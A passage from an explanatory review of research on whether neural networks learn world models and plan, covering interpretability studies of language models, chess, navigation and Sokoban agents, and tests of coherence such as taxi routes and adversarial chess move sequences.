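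Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise the more serious objection, that word associations already contain much of the map. Barenholtz (2026) later measured how much in *World Properties without World Models*. He replaced the language model's activity with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers summarising which words tend to appear near each word. The average vector of the words in a name predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

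The language models did much better, but mainly because they put more places in the right country and more people in the right century. Within a country or century, no method ordered the places or people well. Some of the gap also came from ambiguous names, since the average of the words in a name can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles avoid this problem, and they matched the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death.

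This weakens the case that the network had to do anything elaborate to build a map, but it doesn't show that the map is absent. Word associations contain geography because the world's geography affects what people write. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, make this connection precise for months and dates as well as cities. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The main patterns in a table with this property are waves that repeat every twelve months, so a model that compresses the table can place month number m at

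(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

which arranges the months in a circle. The circle survives even if someone deletes every sentence that mentions two months together. Karkada and colleagues explain this by a hidden variable, such as the season, that affects many other words too. January and February would still share their snow. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other kinds of symmetry, including the relations between musical chords.

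Places and dates can be read from ordinary language models, although much of this information takes little processing of the text to obtain. Gurnee and Tegmark report individual neurons that track place or time, and basic interventions suggesting that the model uses them. Neither result shows that a model could use its map to plan a route, and Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a map of this kind is not a model of how the world changes.

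### Combining facts and planning ahead

A language model could store a map but not use it, answering questions about places from memorised phrases instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model developed by Anthropic, uses such internal representations when it answers. Anthropic's researchers built an approximate copy of the network from features that are easier for people to interpret, traced how those features influenced one another, then checked the result by changing activity in the original model.

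When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". They found that features representing Texas, which the question hadn't mentioned, were active before the model answered. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this change should not have produced California's capital. The model must have used the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas, which supports the claim that trained networks form models of the world.

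The same study found planning in rhymed verse. Given a line of poetry ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Although the model was trained to predict one token at a time, it had prepared for a token several words ahead, much as the three-bit network kept a bit it would use later.

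The rhyme is a fact about the text the model is about to write, so it is evidence of planning more than of a world model. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had further training after it learned to predict text, so we can't tell from the study which stage produced these abilities.

### Following a situation as it changes

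Dallas's location is fixed, but many texts describe things that move. Suppose a text describes someone putting a key in a red box and then emptying that box into a blue one. The reader has to infer that the key is now in the blue box.

A 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas tested whether language models represent the situations they read about. As Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe it, the model read English descriptions of a series of actions, and its internal activity contained information about the resulting situation. Probes recovered this information with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect. The model had received extra training on that kind of situation, and there is no evidence that the representation mattered for other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a "local" world model and suspect it is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

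In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Zifan Guo and Andreas studied how models keep track of a changing situation. They reduced the problem to finding the final order of a row of objects after a list of swaps. As with Othello moves, a transformer has too few layers to carry out a long list of swaps one after another, but it can use fewer layers by combining swaps in pairs. Eight swaps become four combined moves, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight. Sixty-four swaps take six rounds. This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result, as long as the moves stay in order.

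Language models trained or fine-tuned on the task learned one of two methods. The first resembles this pairing scheme. The second first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which leaves only 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects, and then narrows those down by combining moves. Both methods can give the right answer on the lists used in training, but they differ markedly in how robust they are. Because the number of layers is fixed, even the pairing scheme must fail on a long enough list unless the model writes down intermediate results.

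These networks represent both the current situation and how it changes. A combined move specifies what a series of swaps would do to any starting order, which is close to a small transition model. The result shows that a language model can learn such a representation, but these networks needed training on swaps to do so, and it remains unclear how much of this language models already do after ordinary training.

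Even a neural network that tracks changes accurately may represent the same situation in different ways. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained small transformers to find routes through a network of 100 points, with about 97% accuracy. Two journeys that have reached the same point and have the same goal leave the same options open, but the transformers' internal activity for such pairs had a similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. Unrelated journeys scored 0.01.

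The activity also contains details of the journey so far, so it can differ even if the network's predictions are consistent. But the difference shows that next-token training creates only weak pressure towards the single representation of each state that the third claim, coherence, would lead us to hope for. Training the network to predict four steps ahead raised the similarity to 0.44, but also made the network more likely to take shortcuts that didn't exist.

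### Predicting what an action will do

The fourth claim is that a network contains a transition model, which lets it predict the result of an action. In *From Word to World* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model that did this almost perfectly in a simulated household. They also tested general-purpose models without fine-tuning, which helps show what the fine-tuning added.

The table gives the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the environment's response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was usually among the best of the models without fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B is a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded episodes.

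| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| Science tasks | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| Text adventure | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| Web shop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |

General training thus gave the larger model considerable ability to predict the results of actions, and training on state changes added much more. The scores probably understate what the general models knew, because a correct prediction in different words counts as wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 13% on the science tasks with no examples and 49% with three. Three examples can't teach much science, but they show how the environment phrases its replies.

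A transition model is useful for planning only if small errors don't ruin longer predictions. To test this, Li, Wang and colleagues had several agents carry out whole tasks inside the fine-tuned model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions the agents chose while working in the real environment. The figure was 91% for the science tasks and 92% for the text adventure, but only 67% for the web shop. One reason for the difference is that the model started the household and science tasks with a full description of the situation, whereas it had no information about what a search in the shop would return.

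This is good behavioural evidence for a transition model, at least in simple environments, though the researchers didn't look for one inside the network. The evidence also falls short of Richens and colleagues' definition, which requires accurate predictions for every action in every state. The training episodes came from a single agent, GPT-4o, so they contain little about actions that GPT-4o seldom tried. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the usefulness of their models depended heavily on the range of behaviour in the training data.

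## What agents trained only on reward represent, and whether they plan

Reward training of language models usually starts from a network that has already learned from human text, so it can't show what reward alone contributes. An agent that starts with random parameters and learns only by acting is a cleaner test. If a map or a plan forms inside it, that must come from the reward, the environment and whatever its designers built in.

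### Chess networks that learn from a search

AlphaZero's reward of +1 or −1 doesn't indicate how to play, but its programmers also supplied the rules and a search algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search. The search more often visits moves that the network rates as likely or that lead to positions for which the network predicts a good result. AlphaZero then plays the move the search visited most.

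Those visits also train the network, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Training pushes the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the visits. Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds a win there and makes 480 of its 800 visits to that move. Training then pushes that probability towards 60%.

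The network therefore gets feedback on every move from a planner that people wrote. If it learns to plan, it may do so by imitating the planner's output, so we can't conclude from AlphaZero that planning emerges from reward alone.

AlphaZero had to learn for itself what makes a position good. Thomas McGrath and his colleagues trained linear probes on copies of the network saved at different stages of training, looking for concepts that human players use, such as material (the total value of each side's pieces), king safety and threats. Many of these became much easier to read from the network as training went on. The network learned the values of the pieces first. It then learned a good deal of basic opening knowledge in a short period, and refined its openings over a much longer one.

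Nobody had labelled positions with these concepts, so the overlap with human ideas is interesting. King safety is better evidence than material, because material is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, which a linear probe could calculate directly from the network's input. King safety depends on how the pieces work together, which takes more processing. Both describe the present position, so neither shows that the network considers future moves.

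### Looking ahead without the search

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for learned look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a program trained in the same way as AlphaZero. They switched off its search and studied only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine its activity square by square.

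In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example one with an extra piece.
2. Copy the activity for a single square from the altered run into the original run.
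3. Measure how much the probability of the correct first move falls.

Copying the activity for the third move's destination square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, which should obviously matter, the most influential of the remaining squares had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a route by which the information travels from the third move's square to the first move's. They removed one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information passes between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability the network gave the correct move. A probe predicted the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

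These results come from selected puzzles, so they don't show that the network looks ahead in every position. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't, because simple heuristics were unlikely to solve those. The effects were also stronger in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) finds that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and about alternative lines, but that this depends heavily on the position.

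The network sometimes finds the winning line but doesn't play it. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, though they were somewhat weaker. The correct line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

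When the researchers changed the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of these puzzles. The training objective wasn't at fault, because the search used in training gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits when run on the same positions. Preferring safe moves probably helped the network in ordinary games, but it kept that preference in rare positions where a safe move was wrong. So a network can contain both an ability to look ahead and heuristics that overrule it.

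### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The blind agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, by Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), have far less help. Each agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and has to reach a point such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of here". It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It receives its position and heading relative to the start, but has no camera or sense of touch. If it walks into a wall, the only sign is that its position hasn't changed as expected.

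The designers gave the agent accurate position readings, a general-purpose memory network, and rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Rewarding progress helps considerably, since the agent doesn't have to find the goal by luck before it gets any reward. But they didn't provide a map, a component suited to storing one, or a loss for predicting the layout of the house.

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in houses they had never visited, but their path efficiency score was only 62.9%. This score divides the length of the shortest possible path by the length of the path taken and counts failures as zero, so a successful 20-metre walk to a goal 10 metres away scores 50%. A hand-written method that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

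The agents relied on memory. An agent that could use only its latest observation almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps. A linear probe on the agent's memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether its last action had caused a collision.

To find out whether the memory contained a map, the researchers let one agent reach its goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent at the original starting point. They had trained the second agent to make the same journey using a memory copied in this way. It scored 85.0% for efficiency and skipped detours that the first agent had made.

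Comparing 85.0% with the first agent's 62.9% overstates how much the memory helped, because the second agent was also trained. The researchers therefore also tried an empty memory and one from an untrained network moved along the same path. Scores were 13 points higher with the trained agent's memory than with either of these. That memory was equally useful for the journey back from the goal to the start, which a stored list of moves would not explain.

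The researchers also trained a separate network to draw the floor plan from the agent's memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the floor area it shared with the true plan by the area that appeared in either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the untrained network's memory. Some of the detail came from the separate network, which had learned what houses usually look like. For example, if the agent had followed one wall, the drawing often included a parallel wall, as in a corridor.

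As we should expect from reward training, the map left out what the agent didn't need. When an agent had explored a dead end and come back, its positions during the detour were harder to recover from its memory than the rest of its route.

The same kind of reward can lead to a map, memorised routes or possibly neither, depending on what the agent senses and how varied its world is. An agent trained in only one house, with fixed coordinates, memorised the shortest paths, and it succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. When Wijmans and colleagues looked for maps in agents with depth cameras, they found no conclusive evidence of any. They suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can see a doorway may not need to remember where the doorway is, much as Brooks argued.

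### Sokoban and the model-free network that plays it

A map shows where things are, but planning also requires working out what a series of actions would do. Researchers have studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. The standard training levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player often has to put off an easy push because it would block a later one.

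*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives the rewards as −0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for finishing the level. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps without taking a box off a target therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. The intermediate rewards help the agent learn but can mislead it, because pushing the nearest box onto a target earns +1 immediately and may make the level impossible to finish.

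The network, which DeepMind researchers designed in 2019, is model-free. It has no copy of the rules, no search program and no loss for predicting the next state. However, its design suits the puzzle. Its activity has the same grid layout as the board, and the same local calculation applies at every square. Its three layers run three times before each action and pass their results on to the next step, so the network can keep working on a problem over time and information can spread from square to square.

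### Plans that researchers can read and change

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked in the agent's network for two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either may be "never". These facts concern the agent's future behaviour, so they aren't visible on the board. Linear probes predicted them far better from the network's activity than similar probes did from the board.

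When the answers are drawn as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network runs, the routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first forms an obvious route, then replaces it with a longer one when the first turns out to be blocked.

To check that the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long path for a box. The agent normally takes the short path. The researchers changed its activity so that the probes gave "never" along the short path and pointed to the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long path in 98.8% of attempts on the agent-path levels and 80.6% on the box-path levels. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8%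 and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

Those levels were simple. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on difficult standard levels, changing the plan at one square at a time. Edits to a box's direction had the intended effect 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% if they counted a success whenever at least one alternative direction worked without obviously trapping the box. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the looser criterion. The plan for the boxes seems to guide the agent much more than the plan for its own steps, which makes sense because solving a Sokoban level is mostly a matter of deciding where the boxes go.

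### Time to think

If the network improves its plan as it runs, it should do better with more time. Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait six steps before its first move, which raised its success rate by 4.7%. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. On levels it solved only with the extra time, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

Bush and colleagues measured the plan directly during such a wait and found that it increasingly matched what the agent went on to do. They also examined copies of the network saved during its first 50 million training steps, and found that it began to benefit reliably from waiting only once they could decode its plans well with probes.

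The agent also learned to give itself extra thinking time, although this was not itself rewarded. Early in a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, despite a penalty of 0.1 for every step. Five wasted steps lose 0.5, and finishing earns 10, so the detour is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about five percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty, the agents replaced much of the walking with waiting.

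### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network plans. The network's main memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, each the size of the board, and 59 of them store parts of the plan. For example, in a grid for "push right", a high number on a square means that a box there will move right.

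Suppose a box stands three squares to the left of a target. The network starts with a high number on the box's square in the "push right" grid. A box pushed right from one square arrives at the next, so the network's weights raise the number there too. Other weights extend the route backwards from the target until the two parts meet. A wall in the way produces a negative number, which spreads back along the route and cancels it. When two routes for a box compete, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

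These weights contain part of a transition model, because they specify where a box will be after each push. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't guarantee this, because the agent pursues a single reward. The model is only partial by their definition, but it formed in a model-free network that was never rewarded for prediction.

When the researchers erased what the 59 grids had stored from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%. The main features of the method also appeared in four other networks they trained independently.

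Researchers disagree about whether to call this a search. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms possible courses of action, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and uses the result to guide its behaviour, and they think this agent does. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reserved "search" for comparing several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't find such values in the network and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

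The 2025 analysis places the network somewhere between planning and using heuristics. The network represents competing routes and selects one, but it doesn't seem to calculate the return from each. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should get a lower score, yet the numbers along a route don't fall with its length. The network tends to select short routes because they connect first, which is a heuristic applied to plans.

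### Larger puzzles and other agents

A network that had learned a fully general method should be able to solve larger puzzles. The original network can't accept a larger board because its output stage has a fixed size. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with simple probes and tried the network on puzzles from existing collections. It solved 221 of 486 puzzles no larger than those in training, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions.

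Larger levels are often harder for reasons other than size, so the researchers also built long zigzag corridors that required no clever choices. The network solved these on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares, but failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however much time it had to compute. In the 2025 work, multiplying the weights that extend a route by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level. Its method could therefore handle long routes, but training had set those weights to a strength suited to small boards.

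Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man game. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. The evidence for planning without a built-in search algorithm therefore comes mainly from one kind of puzzle, and the most detailed evidence comes from a network whose layout matches the board.

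### Agents trained on many tasks

Several well-known experiments used richer environments but relied mostly on behaviour as evidence. In 2019 OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The designers supplied the physics, the ability to grip and lock objects, and time at the start for the hiders to prepare, but gave no reward for using the objects.

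Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. This is good evidence for Silver and colleagues' claim that a simple reward can produce skills it doesn't specify. Competition drove much of the learning, since each new strategy gave the other team a new problem. But a team could discover these tricks by trying many small variations, so the behaviour doesn't show that any agent planned them.

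The skills only partly carried over to other tasks. OpenAI gave the agents further training on five new tests, including ones that required counting and memory. The agents learned faster and scored higher than both comparison groups on three of the five tests.

DeepMind aimed for generality more directly with XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. In 2021 the company trained agents in XLand on millions of tasks, such as bringing two objects together or keeping an object away from an opponent. Each agent received a description of its goal as part of its input and earned reward while the goal was met. On new tasks from the same generator, the agents earned at least some reward on every one that people could solve. Earning some reward is a weak test, however. The agents sometimes passed it by moving objects around until the goal happened to be met, a strategy that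 works on many tasks and doesn't require a model of any of them.

AdA, a 2023 successor, faced new tasks with hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third. It had several attempts at each task and a large memory that carried over between attempts. By trying things and using what it found, it improved about as quickly as people did. Its designers supplied much more than the reward, including a system that chose tasks of suitable difficulty and an extra loss for predicting future rewards. AdA's success is therefore evidence that varied training can teach an agent to learn, but not that reward alone is enough.

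Both XLand agents were general within a very large family of tasks, but the new test tasks had the same physics, kinds of object and ways of specifying a goal as the training tasks. Neither experiment tested whether the agents could cope with a world built on different principles.

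## Whether the learned models are coherent

A program can choose legal moves almost every time without tracking the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because very few positions have a full column.

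A high rate of legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a network is coherent. A coherent network treats two histories alike if, and only if, they lead to the same state.

### Testing coherence on a street grid

Vafa and colleagues base their test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states. It implies that if two states really differ, some series of actions is possible from one but not the other.

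Suppose a city block has a junction at each of its four corners and two-way streets along every side except the top. A car starts at the bottom-left junction.

The routes "north, south" and "east, west" both bring the car back to where it started. A coherent network must therefore allow the same continuations after both, such as "east, north". Vafa and colleagues call this requirement compression.

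The other requirement, distinction, applies to routes that end in different places. "North" takes the car to the top left, and "east, north" takes it to the top right. South is the only legal turn at either junction, so checking the network's next turn can't show whether it confuses them. The second turn differs, because from the top left the car can go "south, east" but not "south, west", and the reverse is true from the top right. A coherent network must allow each of these continuations only where it is legal.

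A network gives every turn some probability, so the researchers count a turn as allowed if its probability is above 1%. They then calculate three scores:

- Compression precision is the share of cases in which the network treats two routes to the same state alike. The researchers generate 30 continuations of one route and check whether the network also allows them after the other. A single disallowed turn counts as a failure.
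- Distinction precision takes the continuations that the network allows after only one of two routes, and gives the share that really are legal after only that one.
- Distinction recall takes the continuations that really are legal after only one of the routes, and gives the share that the network separates correctly.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment used records of where taxi rides in Manhattan began and ended. The researchers generated routes on a map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks. They trained transformers on each set only to predict the next item.

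For journeys that were not in the training data, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest possible route 97% of the time. The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination. All figures in the table are percentages.

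| Training routes | Next turn legal | Junction read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 69 | 8 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 52 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The shortest-path routes averaged about 40 items, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects about a third of them. About a third of routes failed, so one unexpected turn was usually enough to make this network produce an impossible route, although its next turn was almost always legal on ordinary journeys.

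The low distinction recall of the two shortest-path networks is weaker evidence of an incoherent model, because it partly reflects how the test defines an allowed turn. A legal turn that leads away from the destination never appears in a shortest path, so even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give it almost no probability. The compression failures are harder to attribute to the test, because the shortest route from a junction to the destination doesn't depend on how the car reached the junction.

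Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their algorithm added a false street only when no real street fitted a generated route. The map still contained streets that pointed in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not fully explain the network's mistakes.

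Yet only the random-walk network handled detours well. When the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns, 74% of its routes were still valid. Its implied map was wrong in many places, but it could find a valid route from most of the positions that detours led to.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the test on shortest paths with a network trained to predict eight steps ahead, adding a loss that tied these predictions to the network's later internal activity. The average similarity between the network's internal activity for two routes to the same state rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Compression precision rose only from 11% to 14%, and the share of routes that were valid with 1% detours rose only from 69% to 73%. Making the network's representations of the same state more alike did little to make its predictions consistent.

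### Seating puzzles

In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state of a puzzle is the set of seating plans that the statements so far permit. "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave the same single plan as "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either pair.

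OpenAI's GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was 21% and its distinction recall was 56%. Each compression test used five further statements, and a model failed if its verdicts differed on any of them. A model whose verdicts differed at random on about 27% of statements would score 21%, so GPT-4 was inconsistent fairly often, though not on most statements.

No model had distinction recall above 60%. Vafa and colleagues write that none had compression precision above 40%, although their results list 53% for the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. Language models have become much better at reasoning since 2024, so these scores may not hold for current ones.

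### How much structure the data require

The two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained got very different results on the same tests. The network trained on random legal games had a compression precision of 98% and a distinction recall of 100%. The network trained on championship games scored 0% and 27%, respectively.

Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the networks' moves with random legal ones. When each move had a 10% chance of being replaced, the network trained on random games completed 97% of games without an illegal move. The network trained on championship games completed 5%, although it had completed every game when no moves were replaced.

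A natural explanation is that a network learns only as much structure as it needs to predict its training data. Predicting random games requires working out every legal move. In championship games, legal but foolish moves almost never appear, so distinguishing them from illegal ones would barely improve the network's predictions.

But the championship network had also trained on far fewer games. The taxi data separate variety from quantity a little better. The set that imitated traffic had 31 million routes, more than ten times as many as the set of plain shortest paths, and its network was also much larger. That network still did no better on compression than the shortest-path network, and it did worse with detours. The random-walk network was the same size as the traffic network and trained on 91 million routes, so its advantage probably comes mostly from the variety of those routes.

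However, variety in the training data wasn't enough for full coherence. Predicting random walks well requires knowing which turns are legal, yet the network trained on them failed half the compression tests. One reason may be that rare errors add very little to the training loss. If the network wrongly gives a turn a probability of 2%, the loss on the correct turn rises by only about 0.03 bits, but this is enough to fail the test.

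### Searching for a chess network's mistakes

Detours show how a network copes with surprises, but they don't look for its weaknesses. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did this by having an adversary play legal chess moves chosen to make a network break the rules. They trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training objectives. Their strongest attack works as follows:

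1. Begin with a ten-move opening taken from the network's own training data.
2. As White, consider every legal move and find the illegal reply to which the network would then give the highest probability.
3. Play the move that makes this probability as high as possible.
4. Let the network answer with its most likely move, and repeat until it plays an illegal move or the game ends.

No network passed all the tests. One, trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction, chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on test games, but the attack led it to make an illegal move in 97% of 1,000 games. When White instead played the moves that the network rated most likely, with any illegal ones corrected, the network made an illegal move in 17% of games. The network was therefore reliable in the games it tended to produce but had weaknesses that an opponent could find quickly.

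A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess did better, with a failure rate of about 39% under the same attack. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was staying close to familiar games, so they tested it from random legal openings absent from its training data. The failure rate rose to 67% after 10 random moves by each player, and to 86% after 30. If the network applied the rules equally well to every board, its failure rate should not depend so much on how the game began.

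These results complicate the explanation based on random data. Against an opponent who played random moves, the Lichess network failed in 11% of games, compared with 67% for the network trained on 10 million random games. This is the reverse of the Othello result. One possible reason is that a network that plays well can win sooner, and so has fewer chances to make an illegal move. The amount of data also matters. Networks trained on 500,000 games failed against random moves in 95% of games if their training games were random, and in 82% if they were high-quality. The championship Othello network's collapse may therefore be due in large part to its small data set.

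Balogh and Jelasity argue that the board a probe reads from these networks has little effect on the moves they play. The adversary's attack was much weaker when it tried to mislead the probe than when it tried to provoke an illegal move directly. When the attack on the probe did make the Lichess network play an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the probe's board about 81% of the time, so the network usually contained the information needed to reject it.

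However, their probes read the last layer, and the Othello experiments suggest that a network may have finished using its internal board by then. Karvonen also found that editing a chess network's board changed its moves. The attacks therefore show that the networks don't use the board reliably, but the networks may still use it in earlier layers.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Another way to test a world model is to give the network a new task. If the network has learned the state of a system, it should need only a few examples of a quantity that depends on that state to predict its other values. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied this test to planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

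They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions on new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between each planet and its sun, which follows Newton's law:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our solar system, the researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest badly. After fine-tuning it on thousands of other systems, they searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula from each of five samples, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance.

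For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar examples. Its predictions led to the correct law in all five samples. This comparison favours the simple method because a light planet follows almost the same orbit as a heavy one, so the network couldn't infer a planet's mass from its positions. The researchers partly compensated by giving the network two true forces from every test system during fine-tuning. The network's formula was still wrong for two bodies of similar mass, whose motion reveals more about their masses, though the formula did make the force weaken with distance.

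The network could predict orbits without modelling gravity because an undisturbed planet keeps repeating the same ellipse. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described these ellipses accurately before Isaac Newton explained them. A network that has seen enough of an orbit can likewise continue the curve, and the training objective doesn't require it to calculate a force.

In a small additional test, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions from each of five solar systems. They supplied the force at ten positions, without identifying it as a force, and asked the models to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. These models could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so learning a law from text doesn't ensure that a model will recognise where it applies.

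The 2025 study also suggests that Othello networks learn which next moves are allowed rather than the full board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba network, which has a different design, to output the board. It often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same next moves as the correct one. This fits the idea that networks learn the structure their data require, because telling such boards apart doesn't help predict the next move.

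Training on moves still taught the networks a good deal about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned a transformer to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75% of the time if it had started from random parameters. So a network that fails to generalise from a handful of examples may still have learned something useful about the state.

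### What researchers had to build in

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of specific design choices, and changes them one at a time.

The first is how the network received positions. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network began with no information about which bins were close together. After training, a weighted sum of the numbers representing a token predicted its coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate distances accurately, and so can't calculate gravity. They acknowledge that the network might store the map in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

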